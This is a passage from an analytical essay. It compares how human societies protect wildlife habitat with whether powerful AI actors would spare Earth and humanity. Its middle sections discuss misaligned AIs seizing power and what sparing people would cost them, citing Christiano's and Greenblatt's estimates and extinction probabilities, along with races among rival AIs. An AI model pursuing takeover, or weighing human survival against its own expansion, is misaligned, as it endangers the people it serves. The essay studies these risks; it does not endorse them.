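| All unprotected | 10 of 100 | 200 of 400 | 210 of 500 |
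| Matched unprotected | 8 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 18 of 100 |

Comparing the reserves with all unprotected land exaggerates the effect of protection, because most of the unprotected land is flat and easy to reach. People cleared 9 percent of the land inside the reserves and 42 percent outside, which would mean that protection prevented almost four-fifths of the clearing. To match the land fairly, the researchers list the features that affect both where governments put reserves and where people clear land. They then pair each protected square with a similar unprotected one, so 80 of the partners are remote and 20 are near a road. If these partners are typical of remote and roadside land, people will have cleared 18 of them. They cleared only 9 of the protected squares, so protection prevented half of the clearing.

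Location also determines how much land a reserve can save. In this example, protection halves the rate of clearing on both kinds of land, but it saves only 9 squares because so many reserves are in places few people wanted. If the government had protected 80 flat squares and 20 remote ones, the same rules would have saved 21.

Real studies use many features at once, which makes exact matches rare, so researchers often combine the features into a propensity score, the estimated chance that a square with those features would be protected. Joppa and Pfaff's model produces such a score. Researchers pair each protected square with a partner that has nearly the same score, then check that the two groups have similar slopes, distances and other features. Matching cannot correct for a feature that nobody measured. If officials left a valley out of a park because they knew it held gold, and the researchers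 didn't know this, they would credit the park for land that stayed intact because it had no gold to mine.

### What protection adds

*Role of protected areas in mitigating range loss and local extinctions* (Cristiano, Pillay and colleagues, 2025) applied these methods to 483 land mammal species. It compared expert maps of where each species lived around the 1970s with maps for about 2015, using grid squares of roughly 100 square kilometres. On average, the species had disappeared from a third of their former range.

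In areas continuously protected since the 1970s, 10.3 percent of the mammal species in the sample had disappeared locally, compared with 15.8 percent in areas that became reserves after 1970 and 20.7 percent on similar land that had never been protected. These estimates come from a machine-learning model that adjusts for terrain, climate zone, land use, population and travel time to cities. Propensity-score matching gave consistent results.

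Cristiano and colleagues also report that 86 percent of the total loss of range happened outside protected areas, but the comparison between 10.3 and 20.7 percent is better evidence of whether reserves work. Only 5.3 percent of the average species' range was protected in the 1970s, so most of the loss would have happened outside reserves even if reserves had no effect.

That comparison has weaknesses too. Experts drew the two sets of maps decades apart, and their conventions may have changed. The sample covers about 8 percent of land mammal species. The team also included only reserves that still exist, so a reserve that a government abolished because somebody found copper there would not count against protection. The estimate is therefore better evidence of what lasting protection achieves than of what anyone could have expected from a new reserve in 1970.

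In the Peruvian Amazon, Negret and colleagues followed forest loss from 2005 to 2021 in squares 30 metres wide. They paired each protected square with one unprotected square that had a similar propensity score. They also matched squares on the rate of surrounding forest loss before 2005, which makes it less likely that the two groups already had different deforestation trends.

Strict reserves lost 60 percent less forest than their matched squares, and other protected areas lost 49 percent less. (The paper's abstract gives 49 to 53 percent, which is inconsistent with its results section.) Indigenous lands avoided about a fifth of the expected loss. Concessions for uses such as ecotourism and agroforestry avoided 26 percent of the expected loss according to the results section, but 33 percent according to the abstract. Logging concessions lost 13 percent more forest than their matched squares,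 and mining concessions lost 24 percent more.

The true effect of the reserves may be larger, because the team's road maps date from 2018 and a reserve can stop people from building roads. A protected square that stayed roadless for that reason would be matched with an unprotected square that had no roads anyway, so the comparison would not include the benefit of preventing the road.

Protection therefore saves some forest that people would otherwise have cleared, but a large percentage reduction in loss can still be a small amount of forest. The whole Peruvian Amazon lost 3.5 percent of its forest over the period, so halving the loss on an average tract would save less than two hectares in every hundred. Negret and colleagues found that most reserves prevented some deforestation, but that the average amount per reserve was low.

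Protection can also work where pressure on the land is high. Brazil created the Una Biological Reserve in the 1980s in the Atlantic Forest, one of the most threatened forests in the world. According to Cristiano and colleagues, the golden-headed lion tamarin, a monkey found only in that forest, lost 14 percent of its range, less than half the average for the species they studied. One case cannot establish that the reserve limited the loss, but it counts against the idea that reserves succeed only on land nobody wants.

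### When protected land gains value

A deposit of gold or copper can make otherwise cheap forest land expensive. Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Global mining has undermined forest conservation within and beyond protected areas*, combined satellite records of forest loss with maps of mines and reserves. Mining directly destroyed about 12,865 square kilometres of forest between 2001 and 2020. About 11 percent of this, or 1,372 square kilometres, was inside protected areas, and the share rose to about 19 percent in the last five years of the period.

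South America accounted for 85 percent of the loss inside reserves. About 27 percent of the mines that had destroyed protected forest (544 mines) remained active throughout the period, and the loss was accelerating at most of them. Strict reserves accounted for only 5 percent of the area lost, although the difference between categories was not statistically significant. Mining destroyed nearly three times as much forest within ten kilometres outside reserve boundaries as it did inside them. The boundaries may have kept miners out, but the difference may also reflect where the ore is, because Ren and colleagues did not match land inside the reserves with similar land outside.

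The rising share of loss inside reserves may overstate the change in miners' behaviour. The team counted loss as inside a protected area only from the year the area was designated. When a government draws a new reserve around an existing mine, any further clearing there counts as loss inside a reserve, even if the miners do nothing new. The team attributes the pressure to growing demand for minerals, but the data cover forests, mines and boundaries, not prices. They show that legal protection often fails to keep miners out, but are weaker evidence that a rise in the value of the ore brought them in.

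Governments can also change the law to downgrade a protected area (allow more human activity in it), downsize it or degazette it (remove its legal status). Congress downsized Yosemite in 1905. Negret and colleagues cite studies that associate such changes with more deforestation and greater human pressure. Causation could run both ways, since a government may abandon a reserve because people are already clearing it. None of these legal changes happened in the Peruvian Amazon during the years Negret and colleagues studied, so their favourable results describe protection that was not legally weakened.

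Official lists can make such changes hard to follow. Negret and colleagues cite research showing that 42 percent of the sites now reported as "other effective area-based conservation measures" used to be listed as protected areas. Many of these sites may have kept the same rules under a new name, so the figure does not show how many reserves were abolished.

The evidence indicates that protection is easiest to win where the opportunity cost is low, and that it comes under pressure when that cost rises. Pressure does not always succeed, as the defeated dams show. The cost can also fall, as it has where rising crop yields led farmers to abandon poor fields. To survive, protection has to withstand the highest opportunity cost it faces over its whole life, so a low cost on the day of the decision does not guarantee survival.

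This makes the record less encouraging for people than the total area of the world's reserves suggests. Most people live on low ground near roads and cities, the kind of land governments have been least willing to set aside. AI actors might value land differently from farmers and loggers, depending on what their industry needed from it. But if they wanted the same flat, accessible places, people would be asking them to spare the kind of land that humans have seldom spared for other species.

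## What sparing Earth would cost AI actors

AI actors that could work in space would have far more room to choose from than any legislature has had when setting park boundaries. Several writers have therefore argued that these actors would lose almost nothing by sparing Earth, even though people live on its most useful land.

### Estimates as a share of everything within reach

Paul Christiano guessed in 2023 that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. He reasoned that industry growing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat as a by-product, mainly through its effect on the climate, so keeping Earth livable would mean growing a little more slowly. He expected a delay closer to a month than a year, or more like hours or days if AI gained power as suddenly as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. For scale, he put a trillionth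 of humanity's resources at about 100 dollars a year.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar figure in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He assumes that misaligned AIs (ones that act against their developers' intentions) have seized effectively all power. He thinks keeping people physically alive would then probably slow industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and that the AIs would give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

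A delay loses so little on this measure because the universe is large and its galaxies move out of reach slowly. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that something leaving Earth now at the speed of light could reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away. As space expands, that radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in five billion. That is about three galaxies out of 20 billion. A month's delay would lose one part in 60 billion.

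Ord's percentages are nearly the same for slower ships, down to about 2 percent of the speed of light. They depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Ord was writing about humanity's prospects, and in *The precipice* (2020) he calls the relative loss the one "that matters". AI actors might measure losses differently, and in absolute terms a billionth of 20 billion galaxies is still 20 galaxies, each with billions of stars.

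Suppose an AI valued humanity's survival at a fixed amount, less than it could get from one galaxy. It would not give up a galaxy to save people, no matter how many other galaxies it had. An AI that set aside a fixed share of its wealth for people would easily give up a galaxy if it had enough others. The estimates by Christiano and Greenblatt are reassuring only about the second kind of AI.

Greenblatt thinks keeping Earth intact would cost an AI more than keeping human bodies alive, which would in turn cost more than keeping uploads, minds that the AI has scanned and runs as software. To save only the bodies, an AI could let its industry grow until it could build shelters, pause while people moved in, and then boil the oceans. Saving Earth would mean permanently limiting the damage and moving more of the growth to space. In a discussion of his notes, he guessed that this would delay the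 AI by less than three years, and probably less than one. He still puts the cost at under a billionth, while uploads might cost a trillionth or less.

The energy needs of the human body suggest how wide the gap could be. Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* that a person runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The figure excludes the much larger amount of light that crops need, but an AI with good enough technology might make food without crops.

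Only the most expensive of these options would count as sparing the human habitat, so an estimate of what it would cost to keep humans alive can't settle what it would cost to spare Earth. (Greenblatt counts a forced upload as death if the person would object to it after reflection.)

### The sunlight example

The sunlight that AI actors would give up by sparing Earth is the easiest loss to calculate. An AI economy that had outgrown Earth might build a Dyson swarm, a huge number of orbiting collectors that together catch most of the Sun's light. Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* describes how a civilisation could build one from material taken from Mercury and use it to launch probes to other galaxies. According to Armstrong's *The far future of intelligent life*, half of Mercury's mass would be enough for a sphere half a millimetre thick at the planet's distance from the Sun,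 and most of the swarm would be thin mirrors.

This plan does not require Earth as raw material, but the collectors would lie between Earth and the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that each new batch of collectors powers more mining, so the work speeds up. Machines would take 31 years to dismantle Mercury and would move most of its mass in the last four. Earth's daylight would hardly change for more than 25 years, then disappear within about three. The collectors would give off infrared waste heat, but plants cannot live on that.

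To keep Earth lit, the swarm needs a gap. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius *R*, about 6.4 million metres, at a distance *d* of about 150 billion metres. The disc has an area of πR², and a sphere around the Sun at that distance has an area of 4πd². Earth's share of the Sun's sky is therefore:

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Yudkowsky's figure, a little under half a billionth, assumes that the gap moves with Earth, with collectors tilting or steering out of the way as the planet passes and then resuming collection.

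If the collectors do not move aside, the swarm needs a permanent gap along Earth's whole orbit. That gap is a ring with a length of 2πd and a width of 2R, the diameter of Earth. Its share of the sky is:

(2πd × 2R) / 4πd² = R / d ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵

The ring is nearly 100,000 times (4d/R) as large as the moving gap, but it would take up only about one part in 23,000 of the sky.

Both calculations treat the Sun as a point, but it is more than 100 times as wide as Earth, and Earth receives light from its whole face. The Sun's width makes little difference for collectors just inside Earth's orbit. At Mercury's distance, however, letting all of Earth's sunlight through would require a gap about 430,000 kilometres in radius, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, and a permanent ring-shaped gap would take up about 0.7 percent. Most of the light passing through would miss Earth, so collectors farther out could still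 catch it. An AI could therefore keep its energy loss close to Yudkowsky's figure, but only if it designed the whole swarm with Earth in mind.

Someone would also have to keep the gap clear for as long as people depended on it, because collectors fail and can drift into the path of Earth's sunlight.

Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that the loss would be small, but he uses the figure to argue that even a tiny loss gives an indifferent AI a reason to refuse, much as a billionaire won't give 77 dollars to anyone who asks. Christiano thought climate damage from rapid industrial growth was more important than a Dyson swarm, and more plausible. It would also come much earlier, when AI actors had far less to spare.

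### Why Earth would be expensive at first

The estimates so far compare Earth with everything that AI actors might own in the distant future. They would own almost none of that when they first had to decide whether to spare Earth, and nearly every mine, factory, power station and port would still be on Earth. Governments have mostly put reserves on steep land far from roads, but Earth at this stage would be the industrial centre.

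The energy in living things, for example, looks small or large depending on what it is compared with. Christiano considered it a rounding error, and over the long run he is right. Earth has roughly a trillion tonnes of dry living matter, and burning all of it would release about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a twentieth of a millisecond. But that is also about thirty years of humanity's present energy use, so an AI that had not yet left Earth might find it well worth having.

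Heat limits how far industry can grow on Earth's surface, because almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space, while people use about 18 terawatts. A planet's radiation rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so Earth has to warm by about 0.7 degrees Celsius to radiate 1 percent more heat.

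If energy use doubled every year, waste heat would reach 1 percent of absorbed sunlight in about six years and 10 percent, enough for about 7 degrees of warming, less than three and a half years later. The warming estimate leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would add to the warming. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they would take up land.

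Keeping Earth livable would therefore mean capping industry on its surface, perhaps at around a hundred times today's energy use. AI actors would not have to give up anything to limit the heat until they reached that cap, though pollution or mining could do serious damage sooner. They would then have to stop expanding industry on Earth and accept whatever delay that caused.

The cost of a delay depends heavily on who is waiting. The following figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

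| Actor | Cost of waiting a month | Cost of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| A patient actor that counts only the galaxies it can eventually reach | One part in 60 billion | One part in 5 billion |
| An actor that discounts the future at 5 percent a year | 0.4 percent of the value of its plans | 4.8 percent |
| One of two equal rivals whose industries double every year | It ends up 6 percent smaller than its rival | It ends up half the size of its rival |

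The first row uses Ord's yearly loss. In the second, the actor values anything a year away at 1/1.05 of its worth now, so a month's delay loses 1 − 1.05^(−1/12), or about 0.4 percent, of the value. That loss is four million times as large as one billionth, the upper end of the estimates for a patient actor.

In the third row, the rival that waits a month ends up at 2^(−1/12), or 94.4 percent, of the other's size. If both industries keep doubling every year, it never catches up. The same delay matters more when growth is faster. If the industries doubled every month, a month's wait would leave one rival half the size of the other. Restraint that slowed growth year after year would widen the gap each year. A rival growing by 90 percent a year while the other grew by 100 percent would be 40 percent smaller after a decade.

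A company can survive being 6 percent smaller than its competitor, but the same gap could be fatal in a war or in a race for resources that go to whoever arrives first. Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. He argued that developing a few days faster hardly increases what AI systems get as a whole, but can give one of them a much larger share. If both rivals paused for the same month, neither would fall behind, so an agreement to do this could remove most of the disadvantage.

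People would also resist if industry were about to make the planet unlivable, and an AI that wanted to spare them would have to protect itself without killing them. Christiano thought an advanced AI civilisation could do this using much less than a trillionth of its resources. A weaker AI might find it hard. This burden, too, would be greatest early on.

People might hope to cover some of the cost by working for AI actors. The principle of comparative advantage holds that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country makes both hot dogs and buns faster than the other. By specialising and trading, the faster country saves one hour of work in 26 and the slower one saves five in 50. However, the principle compares trading only with not trading, not with taking the other country's land. If an AI could produce more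 with the sunlight and space that people need than people could earn by working, their wages would not cover the cost of leaving those resources to them.

### Whether industry would soon move into space

One reply is that AI actors would soon have little use for Earth, because nearly all the energy and material in the solar system is in space. Earth could become as marginal to them as a mountain top is to a farmer. Sparing it would then cause only a short delay, because the growth they gave up there would matter little to them.

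The length of the delay would depend on how much industry was already in space and how much of Earth's output would be used up in launching more. Suppose that industry doubles every year, both on Earth and in space, and that growth on Earth has to stop when industry in space is a hundredth the size of Earth's. If the factories in space had to grow entirely by themselves, they would need almost seven doublings to match Earth's industry, so the AI economy would run almost seven years behind. If Earth's factories kept working and everything they built could reach space, with nothing used up in launching it, there would be no delay. If launching used up nine-tenths of what they built, the delay would be about three years.

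A patient actor could accept any of these delays, since even if it waited seven years, it would lose only slightly more than a billionth of what it could reach. But if competing actors' industries doubled every year, an actor delayed by seven years would have less than a hundredth of its rival's industry. The reply therefore works for competing AI actors only if, by the time Earth needs protection, much of their industry has already moved or launches have become very cheap.

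Current plans for data centres in orbit give some idea of how far off this is. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that launching a kilogram now costs about $1,500. That would have to fall to around $100 for data centres in orbit to match the cost of those on the ground. Starship might reach that launch cost if SpaceX could reuse each rocket about ten times, but by early 2026 the company had not yet reused the upper stage, the part that reaches orbit.

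AI actors would have an incentive to move to orbit, because a solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. Forethought expects no meaningful share of computing to be in orbit before 2030, but finds it credible that much or even most of the new capacity added in the 2030s could go there. For this forecast, Forethought explicitly assumes that AI does not transform the economy first. AI actors able to threaten the human habitat would probably be much better engineers than people are now, so they might move sooner.

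Putting data centres in orbit would move their demand for power off the planet but leave the mines and chip factories where they are. In Forethought's central case, a gigawatt of computing in orbit costs 35 billion dollars over five years, of which 25.6 billion pays for computing hardware. Factories on Earth would make that hardware. Launching it would also take propellant, about 4,500 tonnes for a fully fuelled Starship lifting 150 tonnes of cargo. Earth would become marginal only once industry in space could build its own replacement equipment, including chips.

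Even then, an AI actor might want Earth in particular. Christiano mentions that it might care about turning Earth itself into a giant data centre. The move into space would also come too late for people if industry had already ruined the climate.

### When a tiny cost is still too much

Greenblatt names three cases in which a very small motivation to keep people alive would not prevent mass death from industrial expansion.

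One is impatience. He has in mind an AI that would lose much more than one part in a million of the value at stake if it were delayed by a month. A discount rate of just 0.0012 percent a year produces a loss of one part in a million over a month, so an AI could seem extremely patient by human standards and still fall into this group. He adds that impatient AIs would have less reason to seize power, since much of the value would be gone by the time they succeeded, and more reason to accept a deal with people.

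Another scenario is an industrial race among AIs that fail to coordinate, in which any AI that protected people would lose a substantial share of its resources.

An AI might also never get round to sparing Earth. People and organisations are bad at pursuing goals that need few resources but are very minor and unrelated to the rest of their work, because even a small task takes attention and planning. Greenblatt finds it plausible but unlikely that AIs would understand that they cared slightly about people and still do nothing. He thinks AIs running a massive industrial expansion might be better able than human organisations to pursue such goals.

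He then gives rough probabilities for the argument, assuming misaligned AIs take over. He gives an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else would reward them for it. He gives a 20 percent chance that one of the exceptions makes a small motivation insufficient. Multiplying 0.85 by the 0.8 chance that no exception does so gives a roughly 70 percent chance that people are protected from industrial expansion.

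Greenblatt adjusts this slightly upwards. He thinks there is perhaps a 30 percent chance that the AIs would give up more than a thousandth of their resources for people, which would probably overcome most of the obstacles. In the earlier illustration, the impatient actor lost four times that much from a month's delay. The AIs might also not want to expand quickly. His resulting estimate is a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. When he includes killing during the takeover and by AIs that want people dead, he expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent.

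These are Greenblatt's own guesses, and he calls the notes "pretty low-effort". He does not derive the 15 percent for extinction from the other numbers. He also doesn't count it as extinction if people survive in shelters or as willing uploads, so the chance that people keep a livable Earth must be lower than the chance that they survive.

The results depend much more on whether AIs care about sparing Earth than on exactly how many resources that would take. One reader of the notes accepted the basic argument but gave no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that AIs would have even a small reason to keep people around. If that estimate replaced Greenblatt's 85 percent and everything else stayed the same, industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of humanity in almost nine cases out of ten.

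Greenblatt's 20 percent for the exceptions is probably too low when many AI systems run industry and none is in charge. His figure also covers takeovers by a single AI, or by a group that acts as one, and such an AI would have no rival to race against. Many separate AI actors would start out in the situation his second exception describes and stay there unless they found a way to restrain one another.

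## Rising wealth: when richer societies protect more

A rich enough actor may not miss what it gives up by sparing a habitat, and rich countries do pay for most of the world's conservation. Countries spend about $14.5 billion a year on conservation within their own borders, 94 percent of it in developed countries, according to figures cited in *Relative efforts of countries to conserve world's megafauna* (Lindsey, Chapron and colleagues, 2017).

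Wealth can help wildlife in several ways. People with more money may spend more of it on nature. Farmers who get more food from each field need fewer fields, so the worst land can return to forest. A rich state can also pay for the rangers and courts that enforce its rules. Human societies have often gained all of these advantages together, but AI actors might gain one without the others.

### How spending on nature responds to income

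Economists describe how spending on something responds to income with a number called the income elasticity:

ε = percentage change in spending / percentage change in income

Suppose a family gives 100 dollars a year to wildlife charities, and its income rises by 10 percent. If it then gives 105 dollars, its giving has risen by 5 percent, so the elasticity is 0.5. If it gives 120 dollars, the elasticity is 2. An elasticity above 1 means the family gives a larger share of its income to wildlife as it gets richer. If the elasticity is between 0 and 1, the amount still grows but the share falls.

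If the elasticity is the same at every income, spending *S* depends on income *Y* like this:

S = k × Y^ε

The constant *k* reflects how much the family cares about wildlife. With an elasticity of 2, doubling the family's income quadruples its giving. If *k* is zero, the family gives nothing at any income.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the richest countries spent a larger share of their gross domestic product (GDP) on conservation at home and abroad than poorer countries did. European countries averaged 0.019 percent and African countries 0.0075 percent. This would fit an elasticity above 1, but it compares countries at one time rather than following them as they get richer. Foreign aid for conservation, however, has not kept up with wealth. Industrialised countries agreed in 1992 to give 2 billion dollars a year, but by 2014 they were giving about 1.1 billion. That amount had hardly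 changed since 2002 although their economies had grown, so the elasticity of this aid was close to zero.

### The environmental Kuznets curve

A growing economy also does damage, which extra spending on nature may or may not make up for. The environmental Kuznets curve is the hypothesis that damage rises while a poor country industrialises, reaches a peak, and then falls as the country becomes rich. It takes its name from the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar curve for inequality. A simple version is:

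D = a + bY − cY²

Here *D* is damage, *Y* is income per head, and *b* and *c* are positive. Damage peaks at an income of *b*/(2*c*). If *b* is 4, *c* is 0.1 and income is in thousands of dollars, damage peaks at $20,000, and a country at $30,000 does as much damage as one at $10,000.

The curve fits some kinds of pollution better than it fits wildlife. Smoke clears soon after factories stop producing it, but a species that dies out while damage is rising does not come back when damage falls. Some studies have found strong support for a Kuznets curve in biodiversity, while others have found mixed evidence or none, according to Johnson, Isaac and colleagues (2023) in *Socioeconomic factors predict population changes of large carnivores better than climate change*.

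Forests have grown back in much of Europe. *Impact of historical land use change on the brown bear habitat connectivity* describes forest spreading for decades over abandoned farmland, especially in remote areas. But a country's forest can also recover because the clearing has moved abroad. Suppose a country clears 100 hectares a year to grow cattle feed. As it gets richer, it stops clearing and imports the feed from a country with yields half as high, where farmers clear 200 hectares a year. The importer's deforestation curve turns down, but the world loses forest twice as fast.

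American bison, for example, were slaughtered for English and German tanneries, but a curve for English or German wildlife would not have shown that loss. Moving such damage elsewhere would help people threatened by AI industry only if it moved off the planet, because every continent shares the same atmosphere.

Johnson and colleagues also tested how development affects large carnivores such as lions, wolves and bears. They collected trends for 1,123 populations between 1970 and 2015 and modelled them using sixteen factors, including habitat loss, climate and the quality of government. They measured development with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Populations tended to fall where the index was rising quickly, and could grow once that rise slowed to less than about 1.2 percent a year. A country's level of development had no clear effect.

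The team then used the model to estimate what the trends would have been without each pressure. Removing growth in development improved the trends far more than removing habitat loss or climate change. Because the model already accounted for local habitat loss, the team suspect that rapid development also makes people less tolerant of dangerous animals. But they did not measure tolerance directly, and only 6 percent of the populations had suffered heavy habitat loss, so they may have underestimated the effect of habitat loss. Rich countries had also lost some of their most vulnerable carnivores before the data began, so they are a doubtful guide to what will happen in countries developing now.

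If the speed of development does the harm, gaining the same wealth faster would be worse for wildlife. An AI economy that doubled every year would grow far faster than any economy in these data, but the direction of the result is not reassuring.

### Tigers among 60 million people

India is the best-known case of a large predator recovering in a crowded country that is still fairly poor. It had about 40,000 tigers at independence in 1947 and only 1,411 in 2006, according to TRT World's *India tiger number tops 3,600, more than 75% of world's big cat*. The latest official estimate, from 2022, is 3,682.

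Using national surveys from 2006 to 2018, Jhala and colleagues report in *Tiger recovery amid people and poverty* (2025) that the area occupied by tigers grew by 30 percent, to about 138,200 square kilometres. Tigers persisted in 35,255 square kilometres of protected land that had plenty of prey and no human residents, and spread from there into connected areas that they now share with about 60 million people. The places where tigers were absent or died out tended to have armed conflict, poverty or extensive changes in land use. Jhala and colleagues conclude that setting land aside for tigers allowed people and tigers to share other land, as long as there was prosperity and political stability.

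The evidence on armed conflict mostly concerns the state's ability to protect its reserves. Conflict contributed to 47 percent of the local tiger extinctions, according to Mongabay India's *The rise, fall and return of India's tigers* (2025), and tigers have been recovering in three reserves where fighting has subsided. Comparing the same reserves before and after fighting subsided is more persuasive than comparing peaceful districts with violent ones, because the location stays the same.

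The link with prosperity is harder to interpret. Near Ranthambore National Park, tiger tourism supports the local economy, so tigers may be a cause of prosperity there as well as a result. Poverty can make people depend on the forest for food, and tigers are scarce in several regions with a history of hunting for bushmeat. But development can also destroy the forest. Jhala calls development a "double-edged sword" in the BBC's *'Key lessons' for conservation as India's tiger population doubles in a decade*. He points out that Malaysia is prosperous and less crowded than India but has failed to revive its tiger population.

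The numbers are disputed. Mongabay India reports that tigers gained 41,767 square kilometres between 2006 and 2018 and disappeared from 17,992. The net gain would be about 23,800 square kilometres, or roughly 21 percent, so the figure of 30 percent may not be a net gain. The ecologist Arjun Gopalaswamy told DW in *Conservation efforts double India's tiger population* (2025) that earlier reports had put the tigers' range 10,000 to 50,000 square kilometres lower. He thinks it is hard to say whether India's tigers have increased at all over two decades.

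Gopalaswamy mainly criticizes how the surveys turn tracks and droppings into a national total. Surveyors estimate tiger density in sampled areas, relate it to the number of signs found there, and use that relationship to estimate tiger numbers elsewhere. In *How "science" can facilitate the politicization of charismatic megafauna counts*, Gopalaswamy, Elliot and colleagues (2022) argue that the relationship varies too much between places and years to support such estimates. The official results also implied that large numbers of tigers moved from poor habitat into the main breeding areas between 2006 and 2010 and back again by 2014, which is unlikely.

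Qureshi, Gopal and Jhala (2019) had already defended the method in *Twisted tale of the tiger* and accused its critics of using inappropriate data. All three work on the official counts, and they wrote the 2025 study with one other researcher. The government's tiger authority funded that study, according to Aarhus University. These ties are a reason for caution, but the study mainly measured where tigers live, which is easier to establish than how many there are. Gopalaswamy and colleagues themselves recommended measuring occupied habitat at large scales.

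A newer government report is less encouraging than the national total. It found that 38 of India's 58 tiger reserves lack adequate prey, good habitat or both, and that tigers are declining in 25, according to Down To Earth's *Two-thirds of India's 58 tiger reserves have either declining prey base*. The recovery is probably real in the states that managed their reserves well, but its size is uncertain. The recovery is better evidence that prosperity and order help an existing conservation programme than that prosperity creates one.

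### Wolves on abandoned farmland

Europe's large carnivores have come back in countries that are much richer than when people eradicated them. Wolves, brown bears and lynx were gone from large parts of the continent by the 1850s, according to *Informing conservation strategies with museum genomics*. *Continuing recovery of wolves in Europe* (2025) reports that Europe had more than 21,500 wolves by 2022, 58 percent more than a decade earlier. The continent also has about 20,500 brown bears and 9,000 Eurasian lynx, according to *Europeans support large carnivore recovery while opposing both further population growth*.

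Farmers helped wildlife partly by abandoning poor fields, where forest and prey then returned. In the mountainous Italian province of South Tyrol, hunters and habitat loss had wiped out red deer and wild boar in the nineteenth century. *Drivers of spatio-temporal population dynamics of game species in a mountain landscape* attributes the recovery of hoofed game there to regulated hunting and to the spread of forest and grassland on land that was bad for farming. More intensive farming on good land also benefited the deer and boar.

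Changes in farming also gave people less reason to kill predators. Most of Europe's meat and dairy now comes from controlled environments that wolves can't enter, according to *Carnivore Management Zones and their Impact on Sheep Farming in Norway*. So carnivores no longer threaten the food supply, though they still kill sheep. The same paper describes successful conservation strategies as perhaps the most important cause of the recovery, and changes in farming as a possible additional one. Laws that limited killing were essential, since wolves can hardly settle in an empty valley if people shoot them when they arrive.

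In June 2025 the European Union moved the wolf from strict protection to a category that permits regulated killing. Europe is no poorer than it was when wolves began to return, so wealth doesn't guarantee that tolerance will last.

How much abandoned land contributes to this recovery depends on human demand for food being limited. The land needed equals food production divided by the yield per hectare, so if production doubles while yields triple, farmers need a third less land. Yields can grow faster than production because each person can eat only so much. AI actors might have no similar limit on their demand for computing or energy, so greater efficiency could lead them to do more with the same land instead of giving any up.

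### Reserves in rich and poor countries

Global studies of reserves link wealth to better outcomes for wildlife more than the carnivore study does. Barnes, Craigie and colleagues (2016), in *Wildlife population trends in protected areas predicted by national socio-economic metrics*, followed 1,902 populations of birds and mammals in 447 reserves between 1970 and 2010. On average the populations grew by 0.52 percent a year, with birds increasing by 1.72 percent and mammals declining by 1 percent. Trends were better in countries with higher scores on the Human Development Index, and also in countries with higher GDP. The size and shape of a reserve had no detectable effect.

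Barnes and colleagues suggest that richer countries can spend more on managing reserves, and that their people depend less on those reserves for firewood and meat. They also mention a possible extinction filter. Richer countries may have lost their most sensitive species long ago, leaving tougher ones that are easier to protect. In that case, earlier destruction would explain part of the better trend.

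The study could not compare these populations with similar ones outside reserves, because too few people monitor wildlife there. The reserves were also older, larger and more remote than most, and the data end before the worst of the recent surge in elephant poaching. The study therefore compares fairly favourable places with one another and does not measure how much wealth helps wildlife.

*Global extent and drivers of mammal population declines in protected areas*, a study of reserves under pressure from illegal hunting, gives some support to the link with development. Among 374 mammal populations in African reserves, declines were more likely in less developed countries. But when the researchers left out elephants, development dropped out of their final model. The African result may depend largely on elephants, whose ivory makes them unusually expensive to guard.

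The level and speed of development are also hard to separate, because growth in the Human Development Index tends to slow as countries develop. In a study that measures only the level, the benefits of slower change could therefore look like benefits of wealth. This might explain some of the disagreement between Barnes's team and Johnson's, although they also studied different animals and Johnson's team did not look only at reserves.

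The strongest performers on another measure were not the richest countries. Lindsey and colleagues ranked 152 countries on what they did for megafauna, meaning carnivores of at least 15 kilograms and other land mammals of at least 100. Their index multiplies several components and takes the logarithm:

Index = log(A_H × A_C × P_H × P_C × F)

*A_H* adds up the percentages of a country that each large herbivore species occupies, and *A_C* does the same for large carnivores. *P_H* and *P_C* are the shares of those ranges under strict protection, and *F* is the share of GDP spent on conservation. Because the components multiply, a country that does very badly on one cannot easily make up for it on another.

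Botswana scored highest, followed by Namibia, Tanzania, Bhutan and Zimbabwe. Countries with above-average scores had a mean income of about 15,600 dollars per head, compared with 24,100 for the rest. About 70 percent of African countries scored above average, while 21 percent of European countries were among the worst performers.

However, countries earn part of their score on the index for animals they have not yet lost. A European country that killed its bears and bison centuries ago starts with a low score, whatever it does now. The index does not measure whether populations are growing, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that some high scorers are losing megafauna rapidly. The index also separates conservation spending by purpose only loosely, so Norway's figure, for example, probably includes money for keeping predator numbers down.

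Even so, the ranking counts against the idea that countries have to become rich before they can share land with large animals. So does the increase in Nepal's tigers from 121 in 2009 to 429 in 2026, reported in IANS's *From 121 in 2009 to 429 in 2026, Nepal witnesses significant increase* (2026). Wealth seems to make conservation easier to pay for, but it is neither necessary nor enough. Some of the money poor countries earn from large animals comes from richer visitors, so the wealth that supports a reserve may belong to people who live far away.

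### The billionaire comparison

In the spending formula, wealth multiplies an actor's existing preferences, so an AI actor with a *k* of zero would spend nothing on people no matter how wealthy it was.

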